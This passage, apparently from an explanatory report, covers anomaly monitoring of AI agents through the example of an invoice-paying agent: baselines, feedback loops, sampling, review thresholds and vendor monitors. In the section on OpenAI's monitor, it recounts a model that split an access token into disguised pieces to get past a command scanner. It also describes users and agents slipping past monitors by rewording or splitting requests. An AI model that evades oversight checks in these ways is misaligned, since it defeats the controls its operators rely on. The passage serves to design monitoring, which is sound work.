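The company's list of approved tools is a closer equivalent to a web page, because the company controls it and it gives each tool's name and arguments, much as a web page gives a form's fields. When the company adds a currency converter, the monitor can read the new entry and create a model for calls to the converter without changing the rest of the baseline. The agent's first conversion then needn't raise an alarm. However, the list won't show which amounts or recipients are normal. If an outside supplier can edit a tool's description, the monitor should wait for the company to approve the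 edit.

### Labelling inputs by origin

A monitor can also record who wrote each thing the agent reads. If "3 days" in a supplier's file is labelled as written by the agent, the reviewer knows that the agent may be repeating its own mistake. The monitor can use the same labels to leave the agent's notes out of a baseline meant to describe suppliers.

How much to trust a label depends on its source. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish records that the surrounding software makes automatically, records that a person or model infers afterwards, and statements by the agent itself. They consider the agent's own statements the weakest, since an agent can cite a document it never used. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory store with a stronger kind of label. The software signs each entry with a cryptographic key belonging to the user,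 the agent, or another agent or tool with permission to write. The signature is evidence of who wrote the entry, but not of where the writer got the information.

That information may have come from outside. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that condenses its memories can make an outside observation look like part of the user's own routine. The paper proposes giving each result the label of its least trusted source, unless the system records a specific decision to upgrade it. If the invoice agent combines an employee's note with a supplier's email, the summary is labelled external. But this agent reads supplier emails in almost every session, so most of its notes might soon be labelled external, and the label would then do little to distinguish them.

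Labels also fail when an output returns through someone outside the company. If the agent puts its price estimate in a purchase order and the supplier copies the figure into a quote, the quote is labelled as the supplier's. Even a correct label shows only that the agent received a note, not that the note affected its decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that showing such an effect requires other evidence, such as rerunning the step without the note.

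### Comparison streams

An outside price list is one example of a *comparison stream*, data that the agent can't affect. The company can also create one. Suppose it wants to know whether paying "urgent" invoices first has led suppliers to mark more of them urgent. It assigns half its suppliers to the agent at random and the other half to a clerk who ignores the marking. With invented figures, the share of urgent invoices might change like this:

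| Who handles the supplier | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Clerk | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The agent's handling then accounts for about 12 of the 15 points. Random assignment makes it reasonable to assume the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. The comparison fails if suppliers tell each other about the trick, because the agent then influences the clerk's suppliers too. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra urgent invoices are harmful.

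Hospitals can keep a new prediction model from influencing care at first by running it without showing anyone its results. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting infections after surgery, recommends such a silent phase to check the model's live performance. An invoice agent could go through a similar phase in which it reads real invoices but can't send messages, make payments or save notes that anyone else will use. The traces from this period would show how the agent responds to inputs it hasn't influenced, though they would go out of date as the business changed.

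If the company can't keep a group separate, it can switch the agent's behaviour on and off. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) do this in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* because ordinary drift detectors such as ADWIN don't show whether a model caused the drift they detect. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), divides cases into groups and assigns each group a fixed prediction, whatever the model predicts. After a set time, it swaps the predictions. If approving one kind of loan application attracts more of the same kind, applications should increase in whichever group is being approved. The invoice agent's company could similarly pay urgent invoices first in alternate months.

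In simulations where predictions had no effect on later data, CB-PDD raised a false alarm in at most 20% of runs. It also handled other sudden changes, unless they came more often than the swaps. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, which suggests it may also fail to detect rare attacks. Gower-Winter and colleagues had to add the feedback artificially because they knew of no real dataset where such feedback was confirmed.

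They found that the test must be run before the loop settles, because afterwards there is no drift to detect. The method also requires deliberately giving some cases the wrong prediction. That is tolerable when it affects only the order of payments, but not when it means approving a suspicious payment.

### Replaying recorded inputs

Replay can separate a change in the agent from a change in what it reads. Suppose the invoice agent made 100 calls a day in March and makes 160 in October, after a model upgrade. The company gives October's invoices to the March version, which makes 130 calls. About 30 of the extra calls therefore come from the new invoices and 30 from the new version. (Giving March's invoices to the October version might produce a different split, if the upgrade matters more for some invoices than others.)

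The replay needs test copies of the tools, because the real ones would pay the invoices again. It also needs the old model, which a supplier may have withdrawn, and several runs of each session if the model's answers vary.

A more basic difficulty is that the later inputs in a session depend on the agent's earlier actions. If October's version searched for an order number and March's version searches for the supplier's name, the recording contains no result for March's search. The operator can simulate the missing result, or give the March version the recorded history at each step and compare only its next action with the recorded one. The step-by-step method measures how the two versions' decisions differ, but not what would have happened after a different decision.

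October's inputs may also include notes that the agent wrote during the summer, and the replay would count their effect as a change in the inputs. To measure one note's effect, the operator can run the same version of the agent with and without that note. If the agent pays after 3 days with the note and after 30 without it, the note changed the payment date. This works well for a note that someone already suspects, but an agent with thousands of notes may have too many combinations to test.

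### The monitor's own feedback loop

The monitor also affects the data it later learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a *model feedback loop*, the data used to train or test a model depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. In an *outcome feedback loop*, the decision changes the outcome. A monitor creates a model feedback loop when people review only the sessions it flags, and an outcome feedback loop when it stops a session before any harm occurs.

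If the monitor blocks a payment, the company may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Doctors face a similar problem with warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock with only standard care. When a warning leads to extra treatment and the patient recovers, a correct warning can look like a false alarm in the hospital's data.

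*Selective labels* are outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly a model can go wrong if it learns only from them. In their example, everyone would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only the 10% of applicants who belong to one type. The lender's model is so simple that raising its estimate of repayment for this type lowers its estimate for the other. Every repaid loan therefore makes the estimate for the rejected applicants less accurate, and none of them gets a loan that could correct it. The model ends up as far from the right answer as its settings allow, although no applicant has changed.

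A monitor that blocks all new suppliers and learns only from completed payments could have the same problem, which resembles the narrowing that Lane and Brodley found with gated updates. To avoid this, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range for the unknown repayment rate and train against the worst case within it. They prove that this limits how far the model can be from the right one, and that the limit is tighter when the lender sees more outcomes or can justify a narrower range. In a simulated lending market, the results came close to those of a lender that saw every outcome.

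The choice of what to review can also distort the apparent mix of problems. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compares two rules for choosing which accounts to watch. Attacks on people's identity made up 1.94% of labelled replies under one rule (281 of 14,471) and 18.01% under the other (174 of 966). The labels came from the same source, so a company that switched from the first rule to the second might think such attacks had become nine times as common.

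Users and agents may also change their behaviour after a flag. A user whose request was paused may reword it, split it into smaller requests or move to an agent without a monitor. The agent may read the error message and try another tool. A drop in flags could therefore mean that there is less harm or that users and agents have become better at evading the monitor.

An experiment can measure this response if the sessions are safe enough to continue. For example, the operator could randomly show users a warning in half of the borderline sessions and record how many reword their request. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study such tests for predictions that may change outcomes. If the shares in the two groups are a and b, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

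N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

If 10% of users reword their request without a warning and 15% do so with one, N is about 336. If the warning raises the share only to 11%, N is about 7,200. With N cases, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so a careful operator would plan for roughly twice as many. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available cases *regions of indistinguishability*.

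### What hospitals do when predictions change treatment

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment after five days. Suppose the algorithm identifies 100 patients as high-risk, and 60 of them would return without a follow-up. If all 100 get one and it prevents half of the returns, only 30 come back. The algorithm's high-risk predictions then appear to be right 30% of the time, but without the appointments they would have been right 60% of the time.

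The bias goes the other way for patients the algorithm considers low-risk. Those who go home without an appointment tend to be the safest, so the predictions look more accurate than they are. An operator who judged an agent monitor in this way could wrongly relax rules that had prevented harm and also trust the monitor too much about the sessions it let through.

One solution is to assign appointments at random with known probabilities, then weight each patient's outcome by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. If a patient had a 20% chance of going home without an appointment and did so, their outcome counts five times in the estimate for patients without one, because it also represents similar patients who did get an appointment.

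Without randomisation, the hospital can estimate the probabilities from clinicians' past decisions, but the result depends on two assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of each treatment, which becomes less likely as the algorithm gets more accurate. The data must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which the hospital can't verify. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a case where the second assumption fails because doctors decide whom to test for a heart condition partly on information that the prediction model never receives. Similarly, a reviewer might pick a session because a supplier phoned to complain, and the trace wouldn't contain the call.

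Feng and colleagues compared several CUSUM-based monitoring procedures in twelve simulated situations where patients' risk suddenly rose. A naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the algorithm's apparent accuracy had already fallen when the hospital started using it. In other situations it was among the slowest. The most consistent of the corrected procedures checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, which doesn't require weights. Randomisation sped up the detection of changes among patients with appointments but slowed it among those without, because it moved patients from the second group to the first.

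An operator can't release payments to suspected thieves at random, but it could randomly release borderline sessions in which the agent only drafts payments, or let blocked sessions finish on a test copy of the company's systems. If neither is possible, a reviewer can judge what the session was about to do. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach with cardiac arrest patients. When a treatment decision leaves it unknown whether a patient would have recovered, experts estimate the outcome, and the evaluation keeps these cases separate from those with a known outcome.

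### Estimating the harm rate from a random sample

Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month and 100 of them are harmful, though nobody knows this. The monitor flags 200 sessions, of which 60 are harmful. The other 40 harmful sessions are among the 9,800 it doesn't flag. Assume reviewers always recognise a harmful session when they see one.

If they review only the flagged sessions, they find harm in 30% of them, which is 30 times the true rate for all sessions. If they instead assume that every unflagged session is harmless, they get 60/10,000 = 0.6%, which is too low. From the reviews alone, they can conclude only that the rate is between 0.6% and 98.6%, because any number of the 9,800 unflagged sessions could be harmful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that selective labels generally leave a range of possible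 values like this, and that measures based only on visible outcomes may overstate accuracy.

Now suppose the reviewers also check 500 unflagged sessions chosen at random and find two that are harmful. Each session in the sample represents 9,800/500 = 19.6 unflagged sessions, so the estimated total is 60 + 2 × 19.6 = 99.2:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use flagged sessions only | 60 / 200 | 30% |
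| Treat all unflagged sessions as harmless | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Add a random sample of unflagged sessions | (60 + 2 × 19.6) / 10,000 | 0.99% |
| True rate | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |

The sample also lets the company estimate for the first time how many harmful sessions the monitor misses. The monitor has caught about 60 of 99, or 61%.

The estimate is correct on average, but one from a single sample can be far from the true rate. With two harmful sessions in 500, the 95% confidence interval for the overall harm rate is about 0.65% to 2.0%. At 15 minutes per session, reviewing the sample takes 125 hours, compared with 50 hours for the flagged sessions. If 10 harmful sessions were hidden among a million, a monthly sample of 500 would include one about once every 17 years.

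The operator can make better use of the reviewers' time by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely, as long as every session has a known chance of selection. Suppose the reviewers check 400 of the 1,000 unflagged sessions with the highest anomaly scores and 100 of the other 8,800. In the estimate, each checked session from the first group then counts 2.5 times, and each from the second counts 88 times. If 30 of the 40 missed sessions are in the first group, the reviewers will find about 12 of them, while a simple random sample of the same size would find about two missed sessions in total. But the sample from the second group will usually contain none of the other 10, and each one it does contain will add 88 to the estimate.

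Reviewers may also be more likely to find harm in a session if they know the monitor flagged it. Feng and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop in hospitals, where doctors may be more likely to readmit patients whom the algorithm had classified as high-risk. The operator can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and sampled sessions in one queue and hiding which ones were flagged until the reviewer has decided.

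## How should flagging and updating be combined in practice?

Cloud companies and AI developers have publicly described the monitors they sell or use for agents. They explain in some detail what causes a flag and who reviews it, but say much less about whether flagged data later count as normal.

### Rolling baselines at AWS

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends that the operator keep moving the baseline forward after the first two to four weeks of measurements. AWS suggests weekly windows for an agent that its developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows for a stable one. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day.

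AWS also routes anomalies by type. Performance problems go to an automated investigation, changes in behaviour go to a human reviewer, and security anomalies are escalated at once. The invoice agent's day of 160 calls could belong in any of these queues, because a retry loop, an upgrade or fraud could have caused it. Someone has to work out the likely cause before routing it. AWS recommends comparing anomalies with deployment dates, which could point to an upgrade but wouldn't distinguish a retry loop from fraud.

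The guidance doesn't mention whether flagged days enter the next window, but the documentation for CloudWatch, a tool it recommends, partly answers the question. AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* (2026) explains that the tool trains on up to two weeks of data and retrains itself when values change. Users can exclude chosen periods, so CloudWatch seems to train on unusual data unless someone does. Consistent with this, AWS's troubleshooting advice warns that the model may reflect spikes from the previous 14 days, and that the expected range can take up to several hours to adapt after a sudden change. If CloudWatch adapted that quickly to the invoice agent's hourly calls, an alarm about forged invoices could stop by Monday evening.

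AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it critical to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. An operator can do this for events with known dates, but not for an attack that nobody has noticed. The two-week limit on training data is also awkward for an agent with a monthly cycle, because the data no longer include the last month-end by the time the next one arrives.

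Elastic, which makes software for searching and analysing logs, has an anomaly detector with separate settings for flagging data and for updating its model of normal. One setting hides a result but still adds the data to the model. Another reports the result but leaves the model unchanged. The detector wasn't designed specifically for AI agents, but it shows that a working product can separate the two decisions.

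### Google's and OpenAI's monitors

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes how it would handle an agent that looks up a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The statistical layer flags the session for its many repeated calls. A language model then analyses the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user. The finding is rated critical, with a probability of 95%, and includes advice such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

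The agent made no errors and broke no explicit rule, so a monitor that checked only for errors and rule violations would have missed the session. But an employee doing the annual stocktake might produce similar calls, and the detector would need information about the stocktake to distinguish the two.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the calls it is analysing. Developers can set their application to block later calls if a finding exceeds chosen levels of severity and probability. Google Cloud lists endless loops, repeated retries and amplified feedback loops among the problems its detectors look for, and it plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Neither account explains how the statistical layer learns what is ordinary, or whether flagged sessions later count as ordinary. If they do,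 enough catalogue copying could lead that layer to classify the practice as normal, and the language model would no longer receive such sessions.

OpenAI built its monitor to judge whole trajectories after one of its models got around a check on single actions. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran, so the text the scanner checked never contained the whole token.

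To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate. The model also didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way each time.

OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt people less often, but doesn't say whether it used users' decisions to resume paused sessions. A user who wants the task finished may resume a session too readily. If the monitor learned from that choice, it could become less likely to pause the next similar session. OpenAI's post doesn't mention a learned baseline, so it gives no guidance on adding flagged sessions to one.

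### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. If such a system continues to learn after it goes on the market or into service, Article 15(4) requires its developers to remove or minimise the risk that possibly biased outputs will affect its later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

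The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement without changing its wording. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

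An agent that pays a company's suppliers is probably not high-risk. Even for a high-risk agent, the provision may not cover every loop. It is debatable whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model never changes but it reads its own saved notes. An adaptive baseline more clearly learns, but it may belong to a separate monitoring product. The article prescribes no method for either case and doesn't address whether a monitor may learn from data it has flagged.

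### When is a flag worth the review?

None of these documents gives a rule for choosing the two thresholds, but a simple comparison of costs can supply one. Suppose it costs C to review a session and, if the session is harmful, the review prevents a loss of L. If the probability of harm is p, reviewing saves pL on average, so the monitor should flag the session when

pL > C, or p > C / L.

If a review takes 15 minutes and costs $20, and a harmful session would cost $5,000, the threshold for review is a 20/5,000 = 0.4% chance of harm. Reviewing at this threshold is worthwhile even though 249 of every 250 reviews find nothing. In the earlier example of a million sessions, only 8% of the 1,090 flags were right, but reviewing them all would cost $21,800 and prevent 90 losses totalling $450,000.

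This assumes that reviewers always recognise harm, that they act before the money is gone, and that reviewing a legitimate session costs nothing beyond their time. Suppose instead that they recognise a share r of harmful sessions and that each pause of a legitimate one costs D. The condition becomes

p > (C + D) / (rL + D).

With r = 0.5 and D = $30, the threshold rises to about 2%. If the reviewers can handle only 100 sessions a day, the operator should send them the 100 with the largest expected savings, which may raise the threshold further.

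The rule requires a probability of harm, and an anomaly score or conformal p-value isn't one. The operator can estimate this probability from past reviews of sessions with similar scores, including some chosen at random. Small probabilities are hard to estimate precisely, though. If reviewers have found 4 harmful sessions among 1,000 similar ones, the estimate is 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%.

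### When is a change safe to absorb?

For the baseline, the operator compares the cost of a wrong update with the cost of waiting. Suppose q is the probability that a change is legitimate and will last. Absorbing a harmful change costs W, and failing to absorb a legitimate one for the time being costs V. The operator should absorb the change when

qV > (1 − q)W, or q / (1 − q) > W / V.

A wrong update might cost $10,000 because the monitor stops flagging two frauds of $5,000 each. Waiting might cost $200 because it leads to ten needless reviews at $20 each. Updating is then worthwhile only if the odds that the change is legitimate are better than 10,000/200 = 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

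If 1 in 50 jumps to 160 calls is an attack and the rest are lasting, legitimate changes, the odds that a jump is legitimate are 49 to 1, so the operator should wait before absorbing the change. Suppose a matching entry in the company's change log accompanies 80% of legitimate jumps but only 4% of attacks. Finding one multiplies the odds by 20, to 980 to 1, which is enough to absorb the change. If attackers knew about planned upgrades and timed 40% of their attacks to match, the entry would only double the odds, to 98 to 1. That is still enough to absorb the change, but the probability of harm is about 1%, so the monitor should also flag the jump.

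With these costs, and if every change is either harmful or both legitimate and lasting, the two rules combine as follows:

| Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Absorb without flagging |
| 0.4% to about 2% | Flag and absorb |
| Above about 2% | Flag and keep out of the baseline |

A gated update uses one threshold to decide both whether to flag an input and whether to update the model of normal, so it can't handle the middle range. If a legitimate change won't recur, such as a one-time clearance of old invoices, waiting to update causes no extra false alarms. V is then zero, and no odds would justify updating the model to include the change.

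Waiting also costs less when an answer will arrive soon. If a reviewer will settle the case tomorrow, waiting may cost only one extra $20 review, and the required odds rise to 500 to 1. So it makes sense for the monitor to hold most flagged data until the review is finished.

### What feedback does to these rules

Both rules assume fixed probabilities and costs, but the monitor's own decisions can change them. A monitor that learns from reviews learns mostly from sessions it flagged, so the operator also needs to review some sessions at random to check whether the threshold is too high. A wrong update can also lead to more wrong updates. In Lane and Brodley's tests, once the profile included an intruder's commands, later ones were more likely to pass as normal.

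Repeated observations can seem more informative than they are. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that a supplier's new payment terms are genuine, and that each independent confirmation would double them. Three would raise the odds to 80 to 1, enough to update the baseline. But if the agent itself wrote the terms in the supplier's file and then read them there in three sessions, those readings add no evidence and the odds are still 10 to 1.

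People may also adapt to the thresholds. A thief who wants $5,000 could ask for 50 payments of $100 in separate sessions. If the monitor evaluates each session alone, a $20 review can save at most $100, so the monitor flags only sessions with at least a 20% chance of being harmful and might pass all 50. To prevent this, it can add up the possible loss across related sessions, much as OpenAI's monitor evaluates a whole trajectory instead of one command.

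### A combined design

An operator can apply these rules using two baselines, a holding area, a log of changes and saved versions of the baseline. The studies described earlier tested some of these parts separately, mostly on data that didn't come from AI agents, but none tested them all together.

The monitor scores each day against both the adaptive baseline and the frozen one, which helps a reviewer see what kind of change has occurred:

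| Unusual by the adaptive baseline? | Unusual by the frozen baseline? | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A sudden change |
| No | Yes | A slow change, or an approved one that the frozen baseline doesn't yet include |
| Yes | No | A return to earlier behaviour, such as after a repair |
| No | No | Ordinary work, or harm that both baselines include |

New data first go into the holding area. If nothing seems wrong with a day, the monitor releases that day's data to the adaptive baseline after a week, which leaves time for a supplier to complain or a bank to reject a payment. Data from a flagged day stay in the holding area until a reviewer decides what to do with them.

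In the earlier example, where calls rose by two a day without setting off an alarm, a seven-day delay makes the adaptive baseline lag further behind, so an alarm sounds on day 23. However, the delay would also make a comparison between the adaptive and frozen baselines react a week later. To avoid this, the monitor can calculate what the adaptive baseline would be if it absorbed everything in the holding area, and compare that figure with the frozen baseline. In the example, this would still detect the rise on day 12.

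Data shouldn't stay in the holding area forever. A reply in the Elastic forum thread *Clarification regarding the model change with "removed all seasonality" annotation text* explains that completely discarding updates for long periods had caused problems, especially when a model started under such a rule and never learned anything. Elastic now gives this data much less weight instead of discarding it. The operator of an agent that handles money may prefer to keep suspicious data out completely but set a deadline, such as two weeks, by which someone must accept it, reject it or give a reason for waiting longer.

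The change log should record each new model, tool and group of suppliers, along with its expected effect. An approval should cover only that effect. For example, if an upgrade is expected to increase the number of calls per invoice, the reviewer can approve a new value for that measurement and leave the limits on invoices and new bank accounts unchanged.

Before each update, the monitor saves the current baseline, along with the dates of the data behind it, the version of the agent it describes, and who approved it and why. If the developer goes back to an earlier model, the operator can restore the matching baseline. Elastic's *Reverting to a model snapshot* describes how to return to a saved model and then replay later data while leaving out a problematic period. The operator would need to keep saved baselines long enough for problems to be discovered. An older edition of Elastic's documentation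 gives a default retention period of one day, which is too short for a fraud discovered after a month.

### The day of 160 calls under three causes

On a normal day, the invoice agent processes about 50 invoices and makes two calls for each. One Monday it makes 160 calls. The monitor flags the day and holds its data. Suppose the cause is an upgrade, a retry loop or a batch of forged invoices. The rest of the trace might look like this:

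| | Upgrade | Retry loop | Forged invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Calls per invoice | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Identical repeated calls | Few | 60 | Few |
| Matching entry in the change log | Yes | No | No |
| Absorb the day? | Yes, after approval | No | No |

If the cause is an upgrade, the change log shows that on Sunday night the developer installed a new model that is expected to check each invoice more carefully. The reviewer confirms that the extra calls are checks and that the payments match the orders. If replaying Monday's invoices through the old version produces only 100 calls, the new invoices didn't cause the increase.

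The reviewer then approves 3.2 calls per invoice as the new normal. One day's data can't show how much this figure usually varies, so the operator could run the new version on a month of stored invoices and use the results as a provisional baseline. If the operator had done this before the upgrade, the baseline for Monday would have been about 160 calls, and no flag would have been needed.

In a retry loop, the connection to the purchase-order system keeps failing and the agent repeats the same look-up. The trace shows the identical calls and error messages, so an automated check could find the cause. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, which covers unexpected spending, recommends written instructions for investigating each type of anomaly. It also recommends sending problems caused by the agent to the agent's developers and infrastructure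 problems to the operations team. A retry loop may need both teams, since the connection failed and the agent kept retrying.

The monitor should keep reporting the fault until someone repairs it, but it can add each new day to one open case instead of sending a new alert. Even if the loop lasts two weeks, none of those days should enter the baseline. The adaptive baseline will then still be at 100 after the repair, so the return to normal won't set off any alarms. The operator can also keep Monday's trace as a test and reject any future baseline that wouldn't flag it. OpenAI did something similar when it turned its model's failures into new evaluations.

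If the loop began on the night of an upgrade, the change log would have a matching entry, and the total number of calls would look as expected. The reviewer has to read enough of the trace to notice that the agent is repeating itself rather than checking the invoices more carefully.

If an attacker has sent 30 forged invoices and planted matching purchase orders, each invoice takes the usual two calls, and each session can look normal. The counts could be the same if the company had bought a competitor, but the change log would normally record the purchase. If it doesn't, the reviewer should phone the purchasing department and check the new bank accounts against a source that the agent can't edit.

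Once there is good reason to suspect an attack, stopping it is more urgent than deciding whether to update the baseline. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends saving the agent's memory, active sessions and unfinished operations before revoking its access, because investigators may otherwise lose evidence. Workflows that depend on the agent then receive a warning and switch to a safe alternative. AWS also recommends that more than one person authorise the agent's return to service.

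Keeping Monday out of the baseline may not be enough. The attacker may have tested the method with one or two forged invoices in earlier weeks, and those would already be in the baseline. The operator would then need to restore a version from before the first forgery and rebuild the baseline without the affected sessions. The agent may also have saved the attacker's bank details in a supplier's file. Restoring the baseline doesn't change that file, so someone must correct it and find every later session that used it. Both repairs require old traces. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would also be a sensible minimum for an agent that sends money.

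### Is it worth the cost and the delay?

Some people who run anomaly detectors doubt that all this work is worthwhile. In another discussion on Elastic's forum, *Does applying custom rules on machine learning jobs altert the ML model?*, a user asks whether to keep anomalies out of the model by hand. The reply says that this is probably not worth the effort, because the detector already limits the anomalies' influence and the user can restore an earlier version of the model if it goes wrong.

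This advice is reasonable when a wrong update does little damage. If a wrong update would cost $200, the same as waiting, the operator can add any change to the baseline that is more likely legitimate than not. An ordinary rolling baseline may be enough for an invoice agent that only drafts payments.

Suppose a company spends half an hour reviewing each of two changes a month for an agent that sends money, and 15 minutes a week comparing the baselines. At $80 an hour, this costs about $160 a month. Preventing one $10,000 mistake every five years would be worth about $167 a month, just enough to cover the work. But a company with 500 agents would spend $80,000 a month, and many of those agents probably couldn't cause a loss that large. It should reserve the full procedure for agents whose mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse.

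Holding data out of the baseline during a review doesn't stop the agent, which makes delay less of a problem. After an upgrade, the agent can keep paying familiar suppliers while the reviewer decides whether 160 calls is normal, and the company might pause only payments to new bank accounts. Grouping repeated alarms into one case carries some risk, because an attack that starts while the case is open could go unnoticed among them. The monitor should therefore send a new alert if anything outside the case changes, such as the number of invoices or the total amount paid.

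### What if someone approves an attack?

A reviewer may still approve a harmful change, particularly if it arrives with a legitimate one. Suppose the forged invoices come on the morning after the upgrade. The agent now processes 80 invoices with 3.2 calls each, making 256 calls. A reviewer who sees the upgrade in the log might approve the whole increase. If the approval covers only the change in calls per invoice, the monitor still flags the jump from 50 to 80 invoices.

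This won't help if the harmful change affects the same measurement as the upgrade. For example, the new model might make one extra call per invoice to send the invoice's contents to an outsider, and that call would be part of the increase the reviewer approved. The operator can reduce this risk by having the reviewer approve particular tools and recipients as well as the number of calls.

A second reviewer can also help. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1%. But the second reviewer may simply trust the first, especially if the first decision is visible. The European Union's AI Act addresses a similar danger by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. It would be better to hide the first decision until the second reviewer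 has made their own. Since this doubles the work, the company could require it only for changes that affect who receives money.

Approvals can also expire. The reviewer might accept the upgrade for 30 days and then check whether it had the expected effect, using, for example, supplier complaints and a few randomly chosen payments. The frozen baseline should keep its old values during this time. If the approval was wrong, the operator still has a reference from before the change and the traces needed to find the affected payments, although the bank may not be able to recover the money.
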